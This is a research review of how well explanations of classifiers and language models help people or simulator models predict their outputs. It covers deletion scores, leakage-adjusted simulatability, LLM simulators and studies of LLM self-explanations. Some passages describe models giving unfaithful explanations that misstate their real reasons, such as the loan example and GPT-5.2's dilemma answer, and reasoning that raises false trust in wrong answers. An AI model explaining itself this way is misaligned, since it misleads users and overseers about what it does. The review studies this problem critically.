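
### Where scores and people agreed

The best evidence for automatic scores comes from an early study of text, Dong Nguyen's *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (2018). Nguyen asked more than 800 crowd workers to predict the labels given by two small neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. Workers saw each text with its 10 or 20 most important words highlighted, and the sample included many texts the network had misclassified.

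Both automatic scores were versions of Deletion. The switching point is the share of words that a program has to delete, most important first, before the label changes. If the label of a 100-word review changes after six deletions, the switching point is 6%. The other score also registers changes that leave the label the same. If *f*(*x*) is the network's probability for its original label, the score for one text is

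1/(*K* + 1) × the sum over *k* = 1 to *K* of [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without its top *k* words)]

with *K* set to 10. A lower switching point is better, and so is a larger fall in probability.

The words came from LIME (with 500 or 5,000 altered copies of each text), from deleting one word at a time, or from gradients. Some workers saw random words instead.

| Highlighted words | Reviews: switching point | Reviews: correct predictions | Newsgroups: switching point | Newsgroups: correct predictions |
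|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4% | 52.2% | 88.8% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 19.7% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 6.6% | 85.1% | 25.9% | 76.1% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 6.4% | 86.8% | 26.6% | 74.4% |
| Gradients | 6.4% | 85.1% | 22.3% | 79.0% |

On the newsgroup messages, ranking the five kinds of highlight by switching point gave the same order as ranking them by people's accuracy. On the reviews, both measures separated random words and the weaker version of LIME from the other three, which scored nearly the same.

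The agreement was much weaker for single texts, where the correlation between the fall in probability and workers' accuracy was at most 0.37. It was strongest for some of the texts that the network had misclassified, where workers could not succeed just by labelling the text correctly. For one group of correctly classified newsgroup messages, the correlation was slightly negative.

The scores also depend on the classifier's confidence. When the network gave a label high confidence, a program had to delete more words to change it, however good the explanation was. Workers also tended to predict confident outputs more accurately. After adjusting for confidence and for the kind of error, Dong Nguyen found that workers' accuracy on the reviews was about 3.7 points lower when the switching point was 10 percentage points higher. But this analysis included the random words, so some of the link comes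 from the easy comparison between them and real explanations.

Dong Nguyen also made explanations worse on purpose, by replacing some of the ten gradient-based words shown for film reviews with random ones. People predicted about 86% of labels correctly with the original words, 80% with two replaced, and 65% with eight replaced. The automatic score, the average fall in probability, shrank from 0.26 to 0.04. Since everything else stayed the same, this is better evidence that the score measures a quality that matters to people than a comparison between methods would be.

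Label leakage probably made the agreement stronger, because workers could see the highlights while they guessed. In film reviews, the words that influence the classifier often suggest the same label to a reader.

A good score helps little when people don't know the word patterns a classifier has learned. In one message from the atheism group, the highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "discussions" and "seminary". The network had learned that these words were more common in the Christianity group and confidently chose that label. Deleting a few of them changed the label, so the explanation had a good switching point. But workers saw that the message was about atheism and guessed the network's label wrong. To guess correctly, they would have needed to know how often each word appeared in the two groups.

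### Accurate explanations that people cannot use

Colin and colleagues point out that a completely faithful explanation can be too complicated for anyone to use. Faithfulness could therefore be necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to help people.

Baer and colleagues tested this in their line-chart experiment, using heatmaps that differed in accuracy but not in appearance. Participants predicted 69.0% of labels correctly with fully accurate heatmaps and 62.5% with 85% coverage, but did little better than chance with 70% or 55% coverage. They could rule out a fall of ten percentage points or more in correct predictions between 70% and 55% coverage.

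The averages hide a split between participants. With perfectly placed heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, while many others stayed close to 50%. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups scored above 75%, so people needed a fairly accurate heatmap to do well at this task.

If real heatmaps work the same way, raising a poor method's score may not help users until the score passes some threshold. The experiment cannot show where that threshold lies for other explanations. In Dong Nguyen's study, by contrast, accuracy declined fairly steadily as random words replaced the real ones. This may be because a single revealing word can help a reader guess a review's label, whereas people had to compare many examples to learn the charts' rule.

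Whether faithfulness is necessary also depends on the task. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, people judged a classifier's labels about as well with Grad-CAM as with maps of eye-catching objects, which were made without using the classifier. They could use what they already knew about the objects. Prior knowledge didn't help with the line charts, so when a heatmap was misplaced, people had nothing else to rely on.

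Automatic tests are most useful for ruling out explanations that could not teach anyone about a particular classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some heatmap methods produce results that do not depend on the model or the data it learned from. Such a heatmap can still look convincing, just as a program that traces edges in a photograph will outline a dog without using a classifier. It might even score well in a user study if the task rewards recognising the dog.

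Baer and colleagues' simulated classifier always gave the correct label for the right reason, so an accurate heatmap also marked the part of the line people should look at. Real classifiers often rely on the wrong thing. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the accuracy of the classifier and of the explanation separately, to test whether people notice a flawed rule when an accurate explanation reveals it.

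## Can a language model take the participant's place?

A language model can take a participant's place in a prediction test at a tiny fraction of the cost, but there is little evidence that explanations that help the model also help people. The model, called a simulator, gets the material a participant would get and guesses the classifier's outputs. Researchers then use the accuracy of its guesses to judge the explanations. Unlike the automatic scores in the previous section, this method at least tests whether some reader can use an explanation.

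The main reason to use a language model is scale. Hase and Bansal's 2,166 responses were too few to show differences between most of their methods. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) complain that user studies are so slow and costly that most test only a few explanation methods, often chosen for their popularity. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o-mini make almost half a million guesses, 20 in each of 24,560 versions of a prediction test, for about $7.

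### Adjusting for leaked answers

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used a simulator to evaluate written reasons, which often state the answer outright. They estimated that reasons written by people gave away the answer for about 85% of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and 97% of sentence pairs.

Their simulator was T5, a language model that they trained to predict another model's outputs. During training they sometimes hid the input or the explanation, so T5 also learned to guess from either one alone. For each test item it made three guesses:

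- *i* = 1 if it was right from the input alone, and 0 otherwise
- *k* = 1 if it was right from the explanation alone, which means that the explanation leaked the answer
- *b* = 1 if it was right from both together

The leakage-adjusted score, or LAS, compares *b* with *i* separately for explanations that leak and explanations that don't:

LAS₀ = average of (*b* − *i*) over items with *k* = 0

LAS₁ = average of (*b* − *i*) over items with *k* = 1

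LAS = ½(LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. On those 80 items, the simulator gets 60 right from the input alone and all 80 with the explanation, so LAS₁ is 20/80, or 0.25. On the other 20, it gets 12 right from the input alone and only 10 with the explanation, so LAS₀ is −0.10. The adjusted score is the average of the two, 7.5 percentage points, although accuracy over all 100 items rises by 18 points.

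The adjustment made a large difference. The table compares explanations written by people with those from four kinds of model. Accuracy is the share of outputs that T5 predicted correctly from both the input and the explanation.

| Source of the explanations | Questions: accuracy | Questions: LAS | Sentence pairs: accuracy | Sentence pairs: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 98.4% | 4.3 |
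| Model that writes a reason for every possible answer, then chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 | 99.8% | 6.7 |
| Model that writes one reason, then answers | 82.2% | 3.8 | 93.9% | 0.6 |
| Model that answers, then justifies its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 | 100.0% | 4.3 |
| Model that explains without seeing its own answer | 81.1% | −7.1 | 93.7% | −15.8 |

The model that justified its answers afterwards had the highest accuracy on the questions, but its adjusted score was slightly below zero. On the sentence pairs, T5 predicted the last model's answers correctly 93.7% of the time, but the few explanations that did not leak tended to mislead T5.

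Pruthi and colleagues' objection to the averaging follows from the formula. If 999 of 1,000 explanations leak, the remaining one gets half the weight. If that one turns a wrong guess into a right one and the other 999 make no difference, LAS₀ is 1 and the overall score is 50 points. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined.

Hase and colleagues also checked T5 against people. Three annotators played the simulator's part for 600 items, giving 1,800 responses. Their judgements of which explanations leaked agreed fairly well with T5's (a correlation of 0.53), but they agreed much less about which explanations helped (0.29). Explanations corrected a wrong guess by T5 on 159 items, but corrected the annotators on only 50 of these. Of the 85 explanations that misled T5, 23 also misled the annotators. T5 may therefore be a reasonable detector of leakage, but it is a poor guide to whether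 a particular explanation will help a person. The annotators were experts and had no training examples to learn from, so the comparison does not closely match an ordinary user study.

### Removing the explanations before the test

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues dealt with leakage by giving the simulator explanations only during training, much as Hase and Bansal did with people in their forward test. They called the classifier the teacher and the simulator the student. They measured the benefit of explanations by how much more often a student trained with them agreed with the teacher on new inputs than a student trained without them.

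The teacher in the main experiment was a BERT classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Each explanation highlighted 10% of the words in a review. Students learned from the highlights in one of two ways. Some received a penalty during training if their attention weights differed from the highlights. Others had to predict the highlighted words as well as the teacher's label.

As a check, Pruthi and colleagues included a code that highlighted the first tenth of the review if the teacher's label was positive and the second tenth if it was negative. Anyone who saw the highlights during the test could work out the label from them. The table shows how often students trained with the attention penalty agreed with the teacher, and the results of a small test with people.

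| Highlighted words | Student trained on 1,000 reviews | Student trained on 2,000 reviews | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | – |
| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% | 75.0% |
| Code for the label | 82.8% | 88.3% | – |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 68.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | – |
| Teacher's attention | 93.9% | 95.2% | 69.0% |

The code made students worse, which is the result a good test should give. The teacher's attention helped most, and highlights taken from it helped even students that have no attention mechanism. The ranking of explanations was broadly similar across students and training methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.52.

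Some of the agreement comes from students learning to recognise a positive review. The teacher was right 93.5% of the time, so a student that always gave the true label would agree with the teacher about that often. The best student in the table reached 95.2%, so it must have learned some of the teacher's mistakes.

The results for people did not follow the same order. Thirty crowd workers each read 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the teacher's labels for 20 new ones, half of which the teacher had misclassified. Workers who had seen random words highlighted did best. With only ten people per group, none of the differences was significant, so the result neither supports nor refutes the students' ranking. The students also had at least 25 times as many examples to learn from.

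### Screening explanations before a user study

Chen and colleagues propose a more modest use for simulators: deciding which explanations are worth testing on people. In their method, SimEvals, the researcher first turns what each participant would see into data, for example a loan application with its SHAP weights, and pairs it with the correct answer to the question in the study. The researcher then trains a machine-learning model on many of these pairs, tests it on new cases, and repeats the process for each kind of explanation.

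The simulator can also answer questions other than forward prediction. In one task, it had to say whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. Each case could come from a different model, so the simulator had to learn how to use the explanation instead of memorising one model's behaviour. In another task, it had to detect faults in a model's training data, such as missing values filled in with the average.

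A simulator's accuracy here measures whether the explanation contains the information needed to answer the question. Chen and colleagues compared simulators with people, using earlier user studies and a new study of their own. When two explanations led to significantly different results for simulators, they found a similar significant difference between people who used them. This is the best evidence for simulators in this section. They warn against drawing conclusions from small differences or using a simulator's accuracy to predict people's.

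Hase and Bansal's study, one of the earlier ones, is a weak basis for comparison because it found only two significant gains. SimEvals also used a different set-up from theirs. Its version of the forward test includes the explanation for each test case, so LIME's weights could reveal the label.

The method is more reliable for rejecting explanations than for choosing them. If a model trained on many cases can't find the answer in an explanation, people probably can't either, unless they have knowledge that the model lacks. But people often fail to use information that a model can extract. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' 2018 study, for example, a small network could predict errors fairly well from heatmaps and questions, but the heatmaps did not help people. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators leave out people's cognitive biases, and they present the method as preparation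 for user studies, not a replacement.

### Prompting instead of training

T5 and the students had to be trained for each experiment. Poché and colleagues instead described the task to a language model in a prompt, much as a researcher would instruct a participant. The prompt could include examples of the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations. The language model then guessed the classifier's outputs for new texts, which came without explanations.

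This method, ConSim, compared explanations based on concepts, which are patterns of activity inside the classifier. The usual version represented each concept by the words that activated it most strongly. The prompt listed the important concepts for each label and sometimes also for each example. The texts were film reviews, tweets labelled by emotion, and short biographies labelled by occupation.

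Scores from different datasets are not comparable, so Poché and colleagues treated the ranking of methods in each setting as a vote. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each pattern of activity by adding parts without subtracting any, came first. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Two methods that capture the most information in the fewest concepts did worse than no explanation at all. Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 gave similar rankings on a smaller set of tests.

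However, explanations made no significant difference to GPT-4o-mini's scores when the prompt used the real class names, which was already a warning sign. Poché and colleagues suspected that the model "shortcuts the task and ignores concepts". They therefore also ran tests with anonymous labels, such as "Class_0" instead of "surgeon", and explanations clearly helped in those tests.

They justified using language models partly by citing a 2024 workshop paper by Francesco Bombassei De Bona and colleagues, which reported high correlations with human performance. But they also wrote that there was "no actual proof" that people would produce the same ranking.

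### Simulators that solve the task themselves

In September 2026, Poché and a partly new team re-examined the method in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used six text datasets, a newer set of simulators and 50 random selections of texts for each setting, and added two other kinds of explanation, word weights and written reasons. The ranking of concept methods stayed broadly the same, but the new tests cast doubt on what that ranking measured.

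As mentioned earlier, simulators scored above 0.7 on several balanced datasets before seeing any of the classifier's outputs. Their prompts contained only a task description and the class names.

A simulator that always gave the true label would score only 0.5. Let *r* be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and *e* the share of its errors. A score of 0.7 means that

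0.5*r* + 0.5*e* = 0.7

Since *r* cannot be more than 1, *e* must be at least 0.4, which means the simulator matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. If it matched only 90% of the correct outputs, it must have matched 50% of the errors.

The simulators' errors were not independent of the classifier's. Perhaps the same texts misled both, or some of the "true" labels were wrong. Either way, a high score on these datasets required no knowledge of the classifier.

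The IMDB film reviews provide the clearest evidence that simulators were solving the task themselves. With only the class names, every simulator agreed with the true labels more than 90% of the time. Across all prompts, simulators agreed with the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time. They did not learn to expect the classifier's mistakes, even when given examples and explanations.

On the other datasets, explanations helped slightly at best. Concepts generally raised the scores of three of the four simulators (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4) by one to three points over the same prompt without them. Word weights helped significantly only with Qwen, and written reasons did not reliably help any simulator. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower with every kind of explanation.

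The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. In one test on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's main concept for "dentist" consisted of words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", which counted in favour of the label. Another method's consisted of "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against it. Qwen's average score was 0.712 with each method.

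Telling the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it did not help and generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most on short texts labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the classifier itself did poorly and the simulators could rely less on their own judgement.

The simulators may still have used the explanations. Guesses from any two kinds of prompt differed 10% to 23% of the time. Some of this may be random variation, but the explanations could also have changed many guesses while making about as many wrong as right. The explanations may also have given the simulators little new information. The 2026 team considers a shared weakness in the test more likely, because the same pattern appeared with three kinds of explanation and three simulators, but does not rule out the alternative.

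### Hidden names and a new kind of leakage

Anonymous labels stop a simulator from answering with the true class name, but it then has to work out that "Class_0" means "surgeon". An explanation can help with this without revealing anything about how the classifier works.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* introduced a deliberately empty explanation that uses the class names as its concepts. If the classifier's output is "surgeon", the explanation is "surgeon". With real class names in the prompt, the simulator's score with this explanation differed from its score without explanations by only 0.2 points. With anonymous labels, the empty explanation beat every real concept method in the test, with an average lead of 2.2 points over the best of them and 13.8 points over no explanation.

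The ranking in the original study may therefore partly reflect how clearly each method revealed the class names. Removing the names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because a concept such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" identifies the class just as well. Agreement between different simulators also offers little reassurance, since they can all use the same shortcut.

The 2026 team makes five recommendations for future tests:

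- Include more of the classifier's errors than would occur naturally.
- Include an empty explanation that leaks the label, to check that real methods can beat it.
- Use several simulators, prefer more capable ones and report the results for each separately.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that a language model cannot easily solve from what it already knows.

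The first recommendation is not enough by itself, since half of the outputs in these samples were already errors. The last one addresses the cause most directly, and the results for emotions suggest it would help.

The simulators in the re-examination had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so the findings may not apply to larger models. A more capable model might make better use of explanations, but it might also be better at the task itself, which could push its score towards 50% on a balanced sample. The datasets were also well known, so the simulators had probably seen them in training.

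### Claims of agreement with people

Some researchers still treat a simulator's score as an approximation of how useful an explanation is to people, as Sun (2026) does in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a PhD thesis from the University of Copenhagen. One chapter, reprinted from a 2025 paper, compares highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. The simulators were BERT and BART models with the same design as the classifiers they had to predict. Pairs of phrases helped most in nine of 12 comparisons, by up to 7.9 points on a measure similar to accuracy.

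The chapter justifies this use of simulators by citing Pruthi and colleagues for a strong correlation between simulators' scores and human studies, but their paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, reports no such correlation. Its test with 30 crowd workers found no significant differences between explanations, and it advises researchers to validate explanations with their intended users wherever possible. When Pruthi and colleagues randomly removed highlights from explanations written by people, student models became less accurate as more highlights were removed (a correlation of −0.72). This shows that simulators respond to the quality of an explanation, but the experiment had no human readers.

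Sun's simulators also saw the explanations during the test, which Pruthi and colleagues had avoided. The chapter argues that this is safe because highlights contain only words from the input and add no information. But the choice of which words to highlight can itself reveal the answer. The code that highlighted the beginning of positive reviews revealed every label this way, using only words from the input.

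The chapter suggests that later studies with people could check whether its measures match how useful explanations are in practice. A direct check would be to give people and simulators the same questions and explanations, as some studies of language models' own explanations have begun to do.

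## Do a language model's own explanations help people predict it?

People who read a language model's explanations of its own answers become much more confident that they can predict the model's answers, but their predictions hardly improve. Other language models predict the answers clearly better with the explanations, so it matters whether a study used people or models to make the predictions.

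A language model that answers only "yes" or "no" is in effect a classifier with two labels, and people can predict its answers to changed questions in much the same way. The main difference is that the model writes the explanation itself. It can write out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought) or justify its answer afterwards.

An ordinary classifier always gives the same input the same label, but a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. This limits how well anyone can predict the model's answers. Asking the model for an explanation can also make its answers less accurate.

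### Precision and generality

Yanda Chen and colleagues developed the method that most later studies adapt. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, they asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it answered "no". The explanation was true and coherent, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

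In the full procedure, language models wrote ten follow-up questions for each explanation. Three crowd workers judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each follow-up, and made no prediction if it did not. They could use common knowledge to fill gaps. For example, if a model had written that omnivores can use chopsticks, they could infer that it would answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can.

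The method produces two scores:

precision = predictions that match the model's answers / predictions made

generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions that allow a prediction

Suppose the BLT explanation lets people predict GPT-4's answers to three follow-up questions, about pork belly, pepperoni and ham, and two of the predictions are correct. Precision is 2/3, or 67%. If a program rates the similarity of the three pairs of questions as 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their average is 0.7, so generality is 1 − 0.7, or 0.3. An explanation that applied to more varied questions would score higher.

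When people made the predictions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% for GPT-4's. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than a justification written after it. As a check, the researchers made the models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure detects bad explanations. People's ratings of an explanation's correctness and coherence were almost uncorrelated with its precision (0.01), although the raters agreed moderately with each other (0.39).

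The study had no baseline in which people made predictions without explanations, so it is unclear how much of the roughly 80% precision came from the explanations. That figure also leaves out the questions for which people could not infer an answer, about 41% of the total. If people had tossed a coin for those, they would have been right on about two-thirds of all the questions.

### Longer answers

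Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the method to news summaries and medical advice. People can't predict a whole summary word for word, so the researchers broke each explanation into separate points. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo's explanation was that a summary should include the key event and a quotation, student annotators checked whether a new article contained these and whether GPT-4 Turbo's summary of it included them. Precision was the share of points that appeared in the new output.

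It was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. Generality was also lower for medical advice, at 0.20 to 0.26, compared with about 0.5 for news summaries. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that medical advice is harder to predict because a small detail can change it. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but tell them to stop taking a supplement if they mention that it contains a lot of caffeine.

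The annotators were people, but they checked finished outputs instead of predicting them. The study also had no baseline, and almost any news summary includes the key event, so readers could expect it without an explanation. Part of the gap between the tasks may come from the procedure, since GPT-4 Turbo broke down 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones.

### Twenty-eight people and seven kinds of question

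In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth included the missing baseline by having 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The volunteers were university students, most of whom often used language models.

Each of the 50 starter questions had seven follow-ups. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 wrote one each, and the other four were versions of the starter question edited in particular ways, such as by reversing an assumption. One starter question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered "no". The follow-up that reversed an assumption was whether they could do so after being altered to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

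The table shows the share of correct predictions, with 100 answers behind each figure.

| Follow-up question | Without explanations | With explanations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replaces the key term with a related one | 76% | 80% | +4 |
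| Changes a word of degree, such as "all" | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| **All questions** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** | **+2.0** |

The overall gain amounts to about 14 more correct answers out of 700. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.614 × 0.386/700 + 0.634 × 0.366/700) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7, so the change is well within sampling error. None of the seven changes is significant on its own either.

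This calculation is only approximate. Comparing each person's answers to the same question in both rounds could narrow the interval, but a net gain of 14 would be significant only if no more than about 50 of the 700 answers had switched between right and wrong. Answers from the same person or about the same starter question tend to be alike, which would widen the interval. Practice could also explain some or all of the gain.

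Hong and Roth are more positive. They conclude that explanations help people predict the model, though they call the improvement modest and uneven and acknowledge that the study was too small to detect small effects reliably. The results are compatible with a useful gain of several points or with no gain.

Volunteers' average confidence in their predictions rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Practice may have contributed to this too, and the confirmation bias described earlier may have as well. People became much more confident without becoming clearly more accurate, which could lead them to rely on predictions they should check.

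Volunteers also wrote down how they made each prediction. Explanations seemed to help when they included a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up. They helped little when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't directly address. After one such change, a volunteer was unsure whether GPT-4 would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800. Some explanations led people to abandon a correct first guess. After reading GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would answer that police officers are in danger.

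### Larger gains for language models

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models. Explanations raised the share of questions predicted correctly by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5, and 15 points for the stronger one, GPT-4.1, compared with two points for people.

Only the models could decline to predict, and declined questions counted as wrong. In one condition, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups that GPT-4 had written. With GPT-4's chain of thought, its score rose from 66% to 81%, and the share of questions it declined fell from 23% to 8%. If GPT-4.1 had answered the declined questions by coin toss, its score would have risen from about 78% to 85%, a gain of about 7 points instead of 15. The same adjustment reduces GPT-3.5's gain in this condition from 33 points to 16, so explanations still helped both models, but only about half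 as much.

The models were also poor substitutes for the volunteers. GPT-3.5 made the same prediction as people on 60.1% of the shared items without explanations and 59.1% with them, where random guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 did no better, with agreement averaging 57% across the seven kinds of question in both rounds. On questions that reversed an assumption, GPT-3.5 agreed with people only 35% of the time without explanations and 30% with them. A gain for either model is therefore weak evidence that people would gain too.

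### Written weights and self-written reasons

Hong and Roth's June 2026 study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared a model's own reasons with explanations based on feature weights. It used GPT-5-mini instead of people to predict how three smaller language models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Each answer was either a short phrase or a statement that the passage contained no answer. The 1,204 follow-up questions were each about the same passage as the original question.

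A program made the weight-based explanations by altering parts of the passage and measuring how the answer changed, much as LIME does. It then put the most important sentence or word into a fixed phrase, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence in more natural language. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to GPT-5-mini's rate of exactly correct predictions.

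| Explanation | Llama 3 (8B) | Mistral (7B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most important sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Evidence rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

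A single word barely helped GPT-5-mini, but a whole sentence helped a good deal. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the evidence in more fluent wording, most of the benefit of the plain sentence disappeared.

Reasoning written before the answer helped most, but much of it was also useful for predicting other models. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24 points and about the other two models by an average of 18 points. Roughly three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the questions, not about Llama. In one example, a model had written that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question was when that office was founded. The reasoning nearly revealed the answer, and another model that read the passage carefully would probably have answered the same way.

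### How an unfaithful explanation can help

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers even if it doesn't describe what caused them. Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort loan applications, and the model refuses an applicant because of her debts but writes that her income is too low. If applicants with higher incomes usually have smaller debts, a reader who expects the model to approve people with higher incomes will often be right, but will be wrong about an applicant with a higher income and the same debts.

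*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that this matters in practice, though again all the participants were models. Eighteen language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered yes-or-no questions based on records about people, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five language models, some of them also among the eighteen, predicted the answers for similar records, with and without seeing the answering model's explanations.

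For every one of the 18 models, explanations made predictions more accurate, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also express this as a share of the largest possible gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations raised the accuracy of predictions about one small model, Gemma 3 4B, from 70.4% to 81.2%. They removed just over a third of the errors, a normalised gain of 10.8/29.6, or 36.5%.

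The researchers then replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The other model could not describe how the original had reached its answer, but its explanation helped almost as much. For GPT-5 models, for example, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families of models. Across the five families, the replacements kept between 88% and 95% of the benefit.

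Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points, which was statistically significant in every model family. They take it as evidence that a model has some knowledge of itself that an outside observer lacks. They may be right, but the difference is only a small part of the benefit, most of which came from reasons that any capable model might give for the same answer.

Explanations also made predictors less likely to expect a change when a model gave the same answer to both records. Predictors made this mistake 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. A predictor less prone to this mistake has less to gain. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three, so the benefit depends on the predictor as well as the explanation.

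Some explanations made predictions worse. After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong on 6% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, although a reader who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course.

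The answers of one model, Qwen3-32B, varied between runs, so even someone who always predicted its most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of only 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had causes other than this randomness.

### How the changed questions affect the verdict

The same explanations can look helpful or useless depending on which follow-up questions researchers choose. Explanations can't improve people's predictions much on easy questions, and they may not cover what has changed in hard ones.

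In Hong and Roth's January study, people and models also differed in which questions explanations helped most with. When the follow-up added background facts, GPT-4's explanations helped people by 6 points, but its chain of thought helped GPT-4.1 by only 1 point. When the follow-up changed a word of degree, people gained 2 points and GPT-4.1 gained 23. Hong and Roth argue that questions with larger gains make a more informative test. But choosing questions this way would favour explanations, because it would drop cases where they make no difference or mislead people. A fair test needs questions chosen for other reasons, such as how often users would ask them.

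Mayne and colleagues criticise follow-up questions that test knowledge the explanation does not contain. In an example from Yanda Chen and colleagues' work, a model compares weights and concludes that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Readers may understand the model's method perfectly and still predict its answer incorrectly, because they don't know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

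Mayne and colleagues instead paired records from existing datasets, choosing pairs that differed in at most two features. This keeps the changes realistic, but it can make unfaithful explanations look better. In the loan example, most real applicants with higher incomes would also have smaller debts, so the wrong reason would usually lead to the right prediction. Changing only the income would expose the error, but might produce applicants the bank rarely sees. Realistic records are therefore better for testing whether explanations help in ordinary use, while changing one feature alone is a better check of whether the stated reason is the real one.

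How much explanations help also depends on the subject of the questions. The normalised gain across all 18 models averaged 43% for diabetes records but only 6% for moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, explanations made predictions about the dilemmas substantially worse.

### What people take from a model's reasoning

Many language models now write long reasoning before they answer, and two studies tested what people learn from reading it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used a form of error prediction. They showed 125 people difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the correct ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. When people also saw the model's full reasoning, they accepted 76% of the correct answers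 and about 55% of the wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues conclude that such reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures are somewhat more favorable, since reading the reasoning raised acceptance much more for correct answers than for wrong ones. But people who read it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Those who read a text arguing both for and against the answer accepted about 47% of the wrong ones, though with only 25 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

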